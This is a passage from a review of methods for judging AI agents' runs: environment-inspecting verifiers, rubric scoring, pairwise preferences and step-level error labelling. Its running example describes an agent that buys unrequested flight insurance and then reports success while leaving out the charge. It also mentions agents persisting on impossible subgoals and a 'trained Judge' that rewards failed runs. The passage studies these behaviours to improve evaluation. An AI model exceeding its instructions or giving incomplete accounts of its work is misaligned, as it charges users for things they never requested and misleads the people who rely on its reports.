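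The researchers also used the verifier's verdicts to train a small agent by reinforcement learning on about 6,000 synthetic tasks. The agent's success rate on OSWorld rose from 22.4% to 34.3%. Training with the best alternative, another evaluator that inspects the environment, raised it to 30.5%. With 16 attempts per task, the training needed about 96,000 verdicts, so each extra step per verdict adds about 96,000 steps in total.

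In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much inspection helps across different kinds of work. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 labelled runs, covering web research, files and databases, and office software. For everything except web research, they replayed the agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment to rebuild the final state, then let the evaluator explore it.

Each evaluator's score is its F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). With tools, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The gains were largest where the evidence was hard to read from a log. GPT-5 mini improved by 31 points on PowerPoint tasks and by less than 2 on databases. More turns with the tools helped, especially the first few, but more reasoning did not always help. GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 at medium reasoning effort and 73.8 at high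 effort.

Shi and colleagues conclude that a weaker model with tools can match the best models without them. That holds for DeepSeek V3.2, but GPT-5 mini with tools and low reasoning effort scored lower than Gemini 3 Pro without tools, which scored 75.1. Budget limits kept the researchers from giving tools to the strongest models, so it isn't clear how much tools would help them.

An F1 score in the seventies is also less impressive than it sounds, because an evaluator that passed every run would score 66.7 if half the runs had succeeded (50% precision and 100% recall). About half of the file and database runs succeeded, and GPT-5 mini with tools scored 67.5 on the file runs and 67.3 on the database runs.

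### Training an evaluator to decide what to inspect

An evaluator with tools can waste a lot of time on unnecessary checks. If a task requires notes on every slide of a presentation, comparing the slides one by one may take dozens of steps, but the evaluator can fail the run as soon as it finds one slide without notes. *VeriCUA* describes an evaluator that learns such shortcuts through reinforcement learning.

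It consists of a small model called the Judge and a separate model called the Probe, which operates the environment and reports back. The Judge writes three to five criteria for the task and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If some are unresolved and none is violated, it can send the unresolved ones to the Probe, at most twice. Only the Judge is trained, so any improvement comes from it requesting better checks or stopping at a better time.

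The Judge's reward depends on whether its verdict was correct and whether it used the Probe:

| Verdict | Without inspection | After inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | -0.7 | -0.3 |

If it reaches no verdict, it gets -1.0. These numbers determine when an inspection is worthwhile. Let p be the Judge's chance of being right if it stops now, and q its chance after an inspection that leads to a verdict. Stopping earns 1.7p − 0.7 on average and inspecting earns q − 0.3, so inspecting pays only when

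q > 1.7p − 0.4

The inspection has to raise the chance of a correct verdict above 0.62 if p is 0.6, and above 0.96 if p is 0.8. Once p passes about 0.82, even a perfect inspection earns less than stopping. The table also gives the same penalty for accepting a failure as for rejecting a success, although false positives usually do more damage in training.

The researchers trained the Judge on OSWorld and measured how often its verdicts agreed with the checkers on three benchmarks:

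| Benchmark | Trained Judge, 4 billion parameters | GPT-5.4 with examples |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| MobileWorld (phone) | 77.5% | 66.3% |
| WebArena-Verified (web) | 62.8% | 58.5% |
| Average | 74.1% | 68.7% |

The trained Judge used 48% to 60% fewer Probe tokens than GPT-5.4 did. In one case, it had to check whether a presentation setting was off. Its request specified the menu to open, and the Probe needed two steps. A Judge without this training named only the setting in its request, and the Probe stopped without an answer after nine steps. But the trained Judge's gain in agreement came mostly from phone tasks. On desktop tasks, which it was trained on, its agreement was almost the same as GPT-5.4's.

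A checker can be wrong, so agreeing with it doesn't make a Judge right. If these OSWorld scripts reject correct runs as often as Cui and colleagues found, some of the disagreements are the scripts' mistakes. A Judge that learns from the scripts' verdicts will learn some of those mistakes too.

The effect on a trained agent was small. *VeriCUA* used the trained Judge's verdicts as rewards for a 4-billion-parameter agent, then gave the agent four attempts at each of 280 tasks. The share it solved at least once rose from 43.9% to 47.1%, or nine more tasks. A second agent, trained on verdicts from a judge that saw only screenshots, solved four more. On 74 tasks involving several applications, which the agents had not practised, the first agent went from 13 solved to 17 and the second reached 15. With so few tasks, the difference between the two agents could easily be chance.

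During this training, the Judge tried to use the Probe for only 4.3% of its verdicts, so nearly all rewards were based on the record alone. Its verdicts agreed with the checkers 81.4% of the time, and its false negative rate was 4.6%. So in at least 13% of its verdicts, the Judge must have accepted a run that the checkers failed. Some of those runs may have been correct, but the rest were failures that earned the agent a reward.

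### What inspection requires

An evaluator can inspect an environment only while it still exists. In a test copy of the airline's site, the developer can leave Ms Ito's booking in place until the evaluator has seen it. On the live site, another user or a scheduled update may change the site's state before the evaluator inspects it.

Rebuilding the state afterwards is not always possible. A saved copy of the whole virtual machine works, but Cui and colleagues point out that saving and restoring it is slow and takes a lot of storage. Replaying the agent's actions takes fewer resources, but the same clicks don't always lead to the same result, and on a live booking site a replay could charge the customer again. *VeriCUA* adds that a matching screenshot doesn't prove the replay worked, because two identical screens can hide different unsaved edits.

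Inspection can also change the evidence. Opening a message may mark it as read, and an evaluator that clicks "save" while checking a document could complete the task it is supposed to judge. *VeriCUA* therefore allows only one verification attempt per final state during training and compares it with attempts on other final states.

Restricting the evaluator to reading lets several verifications share one environment, which takes fewer resources. Cui and colleagues do this with instructions and a second model that screens for actions that would alter the evidence. They then take a majority vote across the verifications, which improves accuracy. Removing the restriction lowered accuracy only slightly, so their verifier seldom changed anything important. They still recommend a sandbox with limited permissions, because a verifier told not to change anything can still do so by mistake.

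The published results come from environments that suit this method. Shi and colleagues dropped office tasks whose final state varied between replays, along with web research on topics where answers change quickly, such as shopping and travel. *VeriCUA* tested its evaluator only on runs that had the same outcome in six re-executions. Both studies would probably have excluded a flight booking on a live website, where prices and seats change by the hour.

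## Scoring a whole run with rubrics and comparisons

On a live website, an evaluator often can't inspect the result afterward, so it has to judge the run from its record. Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Browserbase built an AI judge for such cases called the Universal Verifier. It scores a web agent's whole run against a rubric, which lists criteria and the points for each. Awadallah and colleagues used it to filter Fara-1.5's training runs on live sites for correctness.

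### How the Universal Verifier works

A model first writes the rubric from the user's request, without seeing the run, and checks whether any criterion depends on another. The verifier then gives the run a provisional score using only the text of the agent's actions.

Next, it rates every screenshot's relevance to every criterion and keeps the most relevant few for each. If two are equally relevant, it chooses the later one, which is more likely to show the current state. A screenshot from the middle of a long run can therefore reach the scorer even if it matters to only one criterion. The judge from WebVoyager, an older benchmark of web tasks, instead reads all the screenshots at once, or only the last 30 if there are too many.

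Some criteria apply only under certain conditions, and the verifier drops them if the run didn't meet those conditions. It then scores the run against the rubric again using the screenshots, which override the agent's account. In one run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved on a benchmark by 6.2%, but the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%.

Scoring twice, with and without the screenshots, helps expose invented claims. A scorer that sees the screenshots may use them to support a claim the agent had no basis for making, while one that sees only the actions has to check whether anything the agent did could justify it. The verifier looks more closely where the two scores differ.

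A separate pass then searches for side effects and can add criteria for them. The process score is

process score = points earned on applicable criteria / points available on applicable criteria

As in the login-wall example, an obstacle outside the agent's control doesn't lower the process score. The verifier judges the outcome separately, as pass or fail. It can repeat these last stages several times, then take the median process score and the majority verdict on the outcome. Even without repetition, a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65 model calls.

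### A rubric for Ms Ito's flight

Suppose the user had added that 15 May would do if the 14th was full. The rubric for Ms Ito's booking might then look like this, with scores for the run in which the agent bought insurance:

| Criterion | Points available | From actions alone | With screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Ms Ito's booking | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Move the flight to 14 May | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| If the 14th is full, move it to the 15th | 4 | Undecided | Does not apply |
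| Email Ms Ito the new ticket | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Added after the run: buy nothing the user didn't request | 2 | Not yet added | 0 |

The agent loses a point on the email because no screenshot shows which ticket it attached. Before the side-effect pass, the run has 9 points out of 10. The insurance adds 2 possible points, and the agent earns neither, so the process score is 9/12, or 0.75. If the verifier had kept the criterion about 15 May, the score would have been 9/16, or 0.56, because the agent would have lost points for a problem that never arose. The insurance also makes the outcome a fail.

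The process score is also below the 0.8 that Awadallah and colleagues' filter requires. But if the insurance criterion were worth 1 point instead of 2, the score would be 9/11, or 0.82, and the run would pass. A weight chosen by another model can therefore determine whether the model trains on the insurance purchase.

### How rubrics go wrong

Models writing rubrics often add requirements that the user never asked for. In one task, a user wanted a live music event in Nashville from Eventbrite and some songs by its performers from Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent hadn't supplied these, so it scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without the three invented criteria, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

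A criterion can also test something close to the request but different from it, such as the number of remote job postings when the user asked how many people work remotely.

Another fault is penalising the same mistake several times. One task asked for the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest surname. The agent chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer, and reported Timberlake's net worth. The Universal Verifier deducts points for the wrong name but not for the net worth, because it judges each criterion by the information the agent had at that point. The final answer is still wrong, so the outcome should be a fail.

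This rule can give too much credit. Suppose that at step 4, while working on Ms Ito's booking, the agent opens another passenger's record and never notices. It loses the 2 points for finding her booking but can still earn 4 for changing the date and 4 for sending the email. The total of 8 out of 10 just passes Awadallah and colleagues' filter. Unless the side-effect pass catches the mistake, a run that changed the wrong passenger's flight could enter the training data.

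The rubric's author must not see the run. In early versions of the verifier, a single model call wrote the rubric and scored the run, and the model tended to write criteria that matched what the agent had done. After reading Ms Ito's run, the model might include "add suitable travel insurance" and award points for it. Side effects are an exception because nobody can list every unwanted purchase in advance. Criteria for them can be added after seeing the run, but they are meant to deduct points.

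Rosset and colleagues credit better rubrics with roughly half of the verifier's improvement during development, though they call this evidence anecdotal. One of them worked on the design for three weeks and ran 32 experiments. An AI research agent that started with the code and some general principles, but none of the prompts, ran as many in about a day. Its verifier levelled off at a kappa of about 0.55 against human labels, while the human expert's reached about 0.7. The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and wording to fix individual failures, whereas the expert derived general rules from the logs, such as separating trivial faults from critical ones.

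### Agreement with people

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with WebVoyager's judge and with WebJudge, which comes from the Online-Mind2Web benchmark. They first used 140 runs that their own experts had labelled. To find out whether the advantage came simply from using a newer model, they also ran the older judges on GPT-5.2, and they tried several other models in the Universal Verifier. These are the results for outcomes, where the false negative rate is the share of successful runs that the judge rejected:

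| Judge | Model | Kappa | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 0.53 | 36% | 12% |
| Universal Verifier | o4-mini | 0.59 | 15% | 25% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% |

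A stronger model alone did not bring the older judges up to the Universal Verifier's level. It raised WebVoyager's kappa only to 0.43 and lowered WebJudge's. The Universal Verifier also did better than each older judge when it used the same model as that judge, which supports the researchers' view that its design matters.

But the design alone doesn't explain the very low false positive rate. With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier accepted 36% of the failed runs. GPT-5.2 seems to be a strict judge in all three systems, but it rejects more good runs as a result. The 1% is also a rough figure, and the true rate could be several times higher, because the published rates imply that only about 60 of the 140 runs were failures.

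The expert had used these 140 runs to check each new version of the verifier, and the people who labelled them followed the same guidelines the verifier applies, so the runs were not a fresh test either. Kappa also varied by chance, from 0.64 to 0.71 with identical prompts.

A second set of 106 runs had labels from outside annotators, whom Browserbase managed. The main comparison uses the labels that they gave after reading the Universal Verifier's verdict. The last row uses their earlier labels:

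| Judge | Kappa | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| Universal Verifier | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |
| Universal Verifier, earlier labels | 0.39 | 5% | 62% |

Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. That holds for the labels annotators gave after seeing the verifier's verdict. Before they saw it, their kappa with each other was 0.57 and the verifier's kappa with them was only 0.39. The later labels may well be more accurate, because the verifier had pointed out real mistakes, but they still favour the verifier over judges whose reasoning the annotators never read.

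The people who built the verifier also ran these tests, and some of them have a commercial interest in it. Browserbase's *building verifiers for computer use agents* promotes it as the first verifier accurate enough to trust as a reward model, and the company offers an evaluator based on it. Rosset and colleagues tested how well it judges runs, but that doesn't show what happens when an agent trains against its scores. Awadallah and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, say its labels are noisier than those of the judge they use for tasks that change a simulated site's database.

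Agreement with human labels also depends on who did the labeling. An expert on Rosset's team reviewed 30 runs that Lù and colleagues' annotators had marked as successful, and rejected 8 of them. In one rejected run, the task was to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one with a phone screenshot.

### What strict scoring does to training

Rejecting about a third of the successful runs may be acceptable if it keeps the false positive rate low, since false positives usually do more damage in training. But an overall accuracy score may not show which kind of error a verifier makes. On one benchmark in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), two rubric verifiers had F1 scores too close to distinguish, but one wrongly rejected about 45 more criteria than the other per pass through the tasks.

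Wrong rejections waste good runs, and if they follow a pattern, they can also skew what an agent learns from them. During development, the Universal Verifier kept failing booking runs because the agent's last message didn't restate the details, even though the agent had correctly stopped before paying. An agent trained on those verdicts would probably have learned to write longer closing messages.

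### Choosing between two runs

Someone who can't write down in advance what a good run should include may still be able to say which of two runs is better. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. If runs A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

The predicted probability that a reviewer prefers one run to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. If a reward model scores the clean version of Ms Ito's booking at 2 and the insurance run at 0.5, it predicts an 82% chance that a reviewer will prefer the clean version. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

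*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this model to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal or said she couldn't compare them. A typical answer took three to five seconds. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour.

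In that system, a clip's score was the sum of the rewards for each moment in it, so the reward model learned from people's choices between clips how to score individual moments. The researchers also assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes get even obvious choices wrong. The researchers preferred comparisons to absolute scores mainly because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

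Even at this scale, the researchers had to consider length, because longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent much of their time working out what was happening, so the researchers looked for the shortest clip that avoided this. A reviewer comparing two runs of 300 steps has to read 600 steps to make one choice, and that choice doesn't identify the steps that decided it. If she prefers the clean booking to the insurance run, the reward model could fit her answer equally well by lowering the score of the purchase, the payment or the final report. It needs many more comparisons to distinguish these explanations.

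Runs of different lengths also cause a mathematical problem. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes the usual approach as summing rewards over segments of a fixed length. Adding 0.1 to the reward for every step doesn't affect a comparison between two 12-step segments, because the additions cancel. But if one run has 12 steps and the other has 300, the longer run gains 28.8 points relative to the shorter one. A reward model that sums over whole runs may therefore learn to favour long runs or short ones regardless of what happens in them. Giving each run a single score avoids this, but the model then learns nothing about individual steps.

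### What a preference leaves out

A preference between two runs doesn't show whether either was good enough. Most people would prefer the insurance run to the one that emailed the ticket to the wrong address, since Ms Ito at least gets her ticket. Direct preference optimisation would then make the insurance run, including its unrequested purchase, more likely relative to the other, although both runs failed.

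Some voting systems let people report that both results are bad, then discard that information when ranking. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), people play two browser games that coding agents built for the same task, then vote for either game, a tie or "both bad". A tie and a "both bad" vote each count as half a win for both sides, so the ranking treats two excellent games the same as two unusable ones.

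Developers can reduce the risk by choosing pairs in which the preferred run also meets an absolute standard. For their benchmark of tool-use runs, Wang and colleagues had three AI judges score each run against a rubric. They then paired a run that scored well and met the critical requirements with a lower-ranked one. As a check, two people independently chose the better run in a sample of these pairs.

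### People who compared full agent runs

In *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had users compare complete runs on tasks the users had written themselves. Two anonymous agents attempted each task on identical cloud computers. The user watched recordings of both runs, chose the better one or declared a tie, and marked each run as correct or incorrect. After filtering, the researchers had 2,201 votes from 1,058 users on 12 agents.

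Three annotators relabelled a sample of 100 of these runs and agreed fairly well. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that allows for more than two annotators, was 0.72 for preferences and 0.78 for correctness.

The ranking does not show how often users marked each agent's runs as correct. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first, but users marked only 52.0% of its runs as correct. OpenAI's Operator ranked above CoAct-1, an agent that can also write code, although users marked 37.4% of Operator's runs as correct and 41.8% of CoAct-1's. CoAct-1 appeared in only 110 votes, so their order could change with more data.

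Across the 12 agents, correctness was still the best predictor of how often an agent won, but users also cared about how the agent worked. Wang and colleagues looked closely at 100 selected cases and found that users sometimes preferred an agent that had failed but made useful progress or tried to correct its mistakes. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. These preferences are reasonable, but a reward model trained on the votes would combine them with correctness in a single score.

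A screen recording also leaves out some of what an agent does. Some of CoAct-1's tool calls failed in ways the replay didn't show, so users saw a poor result but not its cause. If an agent bought Ms Ito's insurance through a command instead of a checkout page, people comparing such recordings might miss the purchase.

When both agents succeeded, neither step count nor speed consistently affected users' choices. A developer who wants feedback on efficiency therefore has to ask for it. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of customer-service agents for a ride-hailing company, shows reviewers two successful conversations about the same task and asks only which agent took fewer avoidable detours. It hides the number of tool calls and turns, so reviewers have to judge whether each detour was necessary, and it encourages them to declare a tie when the two are similar.

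*PADMÉ* (2026), which compares agent conversations to test automatic evaluators, also asks people to judge one named criterion at a time. Its instructions warn that a conversation can fail the task and still be better on that criterion. People must pick one conversation even when the two are hard to tell apart, but they also rate their confidence as 0, 50 or 100, which distinguishes a guess from a clear preference.

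*Deep Research Comparator* (2025) collects feedback on individual steps, which none of these questions cover, alongside the comparison. Its annotators, 17 students and industry researchers, chose between reports written by AI research agents and could also vote steps up or down. Each agent gets a Bradley-Terry score for its reports and a separate figure for the share of its step votes that were positive.

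## Labelling individual steps and finding the first error

A vote up or down is often too simple for an agent's step, because some steps are reasonable but achieve nothing, and others look competent but depend on an earlier mistake. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides labelling rules for both cases. Five models attempted the same 200 tasks, and people labelled all 8,509 steps in the resulting 1,000 runs. The tasks come from four older benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that require combining several documents), GAIA (research on the web), BFCL (calling software functions) and τ²-Bench (customer service with a simulated customer).

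### Correct, neutral and wrong steps

A step gets +1 if it is correct and moves the task forward, which includes noticing and fixing an earlier mistake. It gets -1 if it is wrong or harmful, for example because the agent misreads a tool's output, invents evidence, breaks a rule or repeats a failed action without changing anything. It gets 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, such as following a valid link that returns an error page.

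The neutral label exists because agents have to explore: they can't know in advance which menu contains a setting or which search will find a document. With only two labels, a reviewer would have to either penalise a sensible search that found nothing or count it as progress. An agent trained on those penalties might learn to guess instead of searching.

Fan and colleagues also give -1 to every later step that depends on a wrong one, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to a part of the task that the mistake doesn't affect. If the agent had changed the date on another passenger's booking, the change would get -1 however well the agent carried it out. Unlike Uesato and colleagues' convention for mathematics, this rule lets a repair count as correct.

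Under these rules, Ms Ito's run gets eight positive labels and four negative ones:

| Step | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3: Searches for the booking | +1 | Narrows down the options |
| 4: Opens another passenger's record | -1 | Wrong record |
| 5: Goes back | +1 | Corrects the mistake |
| 6–8: Finds the booking and sets the date | +1 | Does what the user asked |
| 9: Adds insurance | -1 | The user didn't request it |
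| 10: Pays | -1 | The payment includes the insurance |
| 11: Emails the ticket | +1 | Doesn't depend on the insurance |
| 12: Reports success | -1 | Leaves out the insurance |

Several of these labels are open to dispute. Step 4 is labelled -1 on the assumption that the list of bookings showed passengers' names. If it showed only reference numbers, opening a record was the only way to find out whose it was, and the step should get 0. Fan and colleagues instruct AI judges not to use hindsight, so a judge has to consider what the agent knew at the time.

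The agent made the payment in step 10 competently, and the step counted as right in the earlier comparison of four bookings. It gets -1 here because the total included insurance because of the agent's own mistake, and the agent paid when it could still have removed it. The user did have to pay for the date change, but a single label has to cover the whole action, which also charged her for insurance she didn't want.

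Step 11 gets +1 because Ms Ito needs her ticket whether or not she has insurance. If someone opened the email and found the old ticket attached, the label would change to -1. Step 12 gets -1 because it omits an 18-dollar charge and the user will read it as a full account. It gets this label even though it may contain no false statement, since the flight did move and the email did go out.

### How often people and models agree on the labels

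Two annotators independently labelled each run in AgentProcessBench and chose the same label for 89.1% of the steps. Cohen's kappa was 0.767, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement. The annotators resolved their disagreements by discussion.

The annotators could also see official solutions and labels from three AI models, which may have drawn them towards the same answers. A separate group labelled 100 of the runs without seeing the models' labels, and their labels matched the original ones on 84.1% of steps. Some of the five-point difference may be due to the models' influence, but the work was harder without those labels. The final labels matched each model's only 67% to 72% of the time, so the annotators didn't simply copy the models.

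In failed runs, 32% to 65% of steps got -1, depending on the benchmark. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* put the share of mistakes in failed runs at no more than 24%. The tasks differ, but the carry-forward rule probably explains part of the gap, because it also counts the steps that depend on a mistake. In successful runs, 4% to 14% of steps were wrong.

Fan and colleagues then asked 20 models to label the same steps. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning turned on, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. A judge that gave every step +1 would have scored roughly 60%, only about 20 points lower. The best open model scored 68.5%.

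Finding the first error was harder. On this measure, a judge gets a run right if its first -1 is at the same step as the annotators' first -1, or if neither gave any. Gemini was right on 65.8% of runs. Suppose a judge gives step 4 of Ms Ito's run a 0 instead of a -1 and labels the other steps correctly. It matches 11 of the 12 labels, or 92%, but it places the first error at step 9, so it gets no credit for the run.

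The carry-forward rule may contribute to the gap, because a judge that notices an error late can still label all the remaining steps correctly. Accuracy on the first error also drops more in long runs. In the longest quarter of runs, the models' step accuracy was 4 to 13 points lower than usual, and their first-error accuracy was 11 to 22 points lower.

Fan and colleagues also found that the two judges they examined closely, Gemini and the best open model, gave +1 too often. Both did worst on neutral steps, which they often labelled as correct. Whether a search was useful may become clear only later, when the agent uses or ignores what it found. In training, this bias would reward steps that contributed nothing or did damage.

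Training on human labels can improve a judge's accuracy. Fan and colleagues trained a judge by reinforcement learning on 800 of the labelled runs, and its step accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. However, each task had five runs, so some tasks may have appeared in both the training and test sets.

### Using step labels to choose among eight runs

Step labels can help a developer choose the best of several finished runs. Fan and colleagues tested this on GAIA with eight runs per task and five AI judges. The simplest method took the first run that the judge considered successful. Another took the run with the highest share of +1 steps. A third combined them by using the step labels to choose among the runs that the judge considered successful. The table shows how often the chosen run had the right answer:

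| Judge | Outcome only | Share of +1 steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

Adding step labels to the outcome verdict helped all five judges. But taking the most common answer, without a judge, scored 49.1%, and only three judges beat that. A perfect judge would have scored 77.4%. The test was also small. All the scores are consistent with 53 tasks, which would mean Gemini's gain from the step labels was a single task.

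Choosing the run with the most +1 steps, rather than the highest share of them, gave worse results with every judge, presumably because long runs accumulate more +1 steps. Using the share can instead favour an agent that gives up. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five models that produced the runs, solved the fewest tasks but had a fairly high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on hard tasks and had less time to make mistakes.

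The carry-forward rule helped only some judges. When Fan and colleagues dropped it and judged each step on its own, the combined method's score fell from 64.2% to 50.9% for DeepSeek with reasoning and from 58.5% to 52.8% for Gemini. For DeepSeek without reasoning, it rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. They conclude that the rule helps when a judge can reliably trace which steps depend on a mistake. If a weaker judge wrongly labels one step as an error, the rule can extend that label to many good steps.

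### Labelling progress towards subgoals

A single label combines several judgments about a step, and two reviewers may disagree about only one of them. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses narrower questions. It splits 305 desktop computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, which the agent must complete in order. For each step, an annotator records which subgoal the agent was working on and whether that subgoal was feasible. If it was, the annotator also records whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal.

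These labels show how far a failed run got. An agent that fails at the ninth subgoal gets more credit than one that fails at the first, although neither produces the finished file needed to pass an outcome check. But subgoals are a poor measure of harm. Ms Ito's booking might have four: find the booking, change the date, pay and send the ticket. The agent completes all four, so the run would score 100% despite the insurance purchase at step 9, which doesn't belong to any of them.

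Wang and colleagues compared two people's independent labels, then tested AI judges against the final human labels. Their best judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. The scores in the last two columns are macro-F1, which averages the F1 for "yes" labels with the F1 for "no" labels, so a judge can't do well just by giving the more common answer:

| Question | Kappa between people | Person's score | Best AI judge's score |
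|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the step for? | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge recognised completion almost as well as people did. The 94.3 figure is somewhat inflated, because it covers only the steps on which the judge had already answered the other three questions correctly. But when Wang and colleagues asked simply whether each subgoal was complete by the end of the run, the judge was right about 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for a person.

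The judge did much worse on feasibility. People marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases, but the judge did so in only 5.1%. More reasoning made this worse, since the same model marked 9.7% as infeasible with reasoning turned off. Feasibility is hard for people to judge too, because a menu option may seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu. A reviewer has to decide whether the task is impossible or the agent hasn't looked hard enough.

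If the judge wrongly assumes that the booking was feasible, it will penalise the agent that met a login wall and honestly reported it, treating its decision to stop as giving up. Training on such verdicts could favour agents that keep trying when they should stop. Some already do this. Claude Sonnet 5 spent an average of 39.8 steps on each infeasible subgoal it attempted, compared with 9.5 for Claude Opus 5.

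Progress can also be ambiguous. Wang and colleagues accept that a judge could reasonably answer yes or no when an agent adds a feature and introduces a bug in the same edit. They still use progress labels to diagnose agents' weaknesses. By this measure, 92.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's clicks made progress, compared with 39.0% of MiniMax M3's, which often missed its intended button. A gap that large is probably real, but smaller differences between agents could come from the judge's errors.

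### Comparing two actions at the same point

*Davinci-Tool* trained an agent on pairs of alternative next actions. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses similar pairs to test process reward models. Each of its 984 test cases contains a run's history up to some point and two possible next actions, one correct and the other plausible but wrong.

The wrong actions came from offline and online sampling. In offline sampling, a model proposed the next action from some point along a reference solution, and the action was counted as wrong if it differed in substance from the reference. This can penalise a valid alternative. In online sampling, an agent attempted the whole task. If it failed, a model that could see the reference solution or its milestones identified the first wrong step and suggested a better action.

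Three AI models then voted on whether the supposedly correct action was better than the wrong one. Li and colleagues kept the cases with unanimous support, discarded those with none and had people check some of the rest. In a sample of 100 cases, the models agreed with human judgment 96% of the time. But this vote doesn't test whether the wrong action was the first error in the run. If the model had missed the error at step 4 of Ms Ito's run and chosen step 9, the resulting pair would still be valid, because skipping the insurance is better than buying it.

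The results suggest that the ability to judge steps in one field doesn't transfer easily to another. Many process reward models trained on mathematics or web browsing scored little or no higher than 55%, when guessing would score 50%. Training on tool-use comparisons helped, but two models trained by imitation lost 20.4% and 13.6% of their accuracy on tasks unlike those in their training data. A version trained by reinforcement learning improved on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

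### The first error and the decisive one

The first error in Ms Ito's run is at step 4, but the agent repaired it one step later. If an unrequested purchase makes the run a failure, the decisive error is at step 9. Someone who wants to know why a run failed needs a label for the decisive error, because the first error may not have affected the outcome.

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as decisive if replacing that action with a correct one, and continuing correctly from there, would have turned the failure into a success, and it looks for the earliest such error. Taken literally, this test would also select step 4, because a run that goes correctly from step 4 onwards succeeds. The instructions to annotators therefore exclude mistakes that the agent later corrects. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds that exclusion into its definition. It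 looks for the earliest step that introduces an error relevant to the failure and still unrepaired at the end, which is step 9.

One of Qi and colleagues' examples is also an airline booking. A customer wanted to change both flights in a reservation and upgrade to business class if it cost no more than 200 dollars. At step 9, the agent ignored the hours when the customer wanted to fly, but it still found a suitable flight in its next turn. At step 13, it left a 30-dollar insurance fee out of its calculations. At step 25, it offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline's rules required the same cabin for the whole reservation. The booking system then rejected its payments, and the agent spent much of the rest of the run trying other ways to pay before passing the customer to a human.

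The annotators chose step 25 as the decisive error. The mistake at step 9 came first but did no harm, and correcting the sum at step 13 would not have made the upgrade possible. The payment failures were the most visible problem, but they happened because the agent was trying to carry out the impossible plan from step 25.

Failed runs often contain many mistakes like these. Qi and colleagues had three people search 50 failed runs from two older benchmarks, and all three agreed on 381 errors, or more than seven per run. After setting aside the decisive error in each run, they classified the other 331:

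| What happened to the error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repaired it | 205 | 61.9% |
| It persisted and affected later steps | 104 | 31.4% |
| It stayed, but nothing depended on it | 22 | 6.6% |

An error of the last kind might be an agent miscounting four search results as two, then never using the count. The exact shares are uncertain because the annotators found the classification difficult. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.538 for finding errors and only 0.378 for deciding what became of them. Still, most errors appear to have been repaired, so a reviewer who stops at the first mistake will often blame the wrong step.

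### Why annotators disagree about the decisive error

Zhang and colleagues collected 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, from coding, terminal, travel-planning, customer-service and web tasks. In most runs, several AI agents worked together in different roles, such as planning, acting and checking the result. Annotators had to name the role responsible for the failure and the step where the decisive error occurred.

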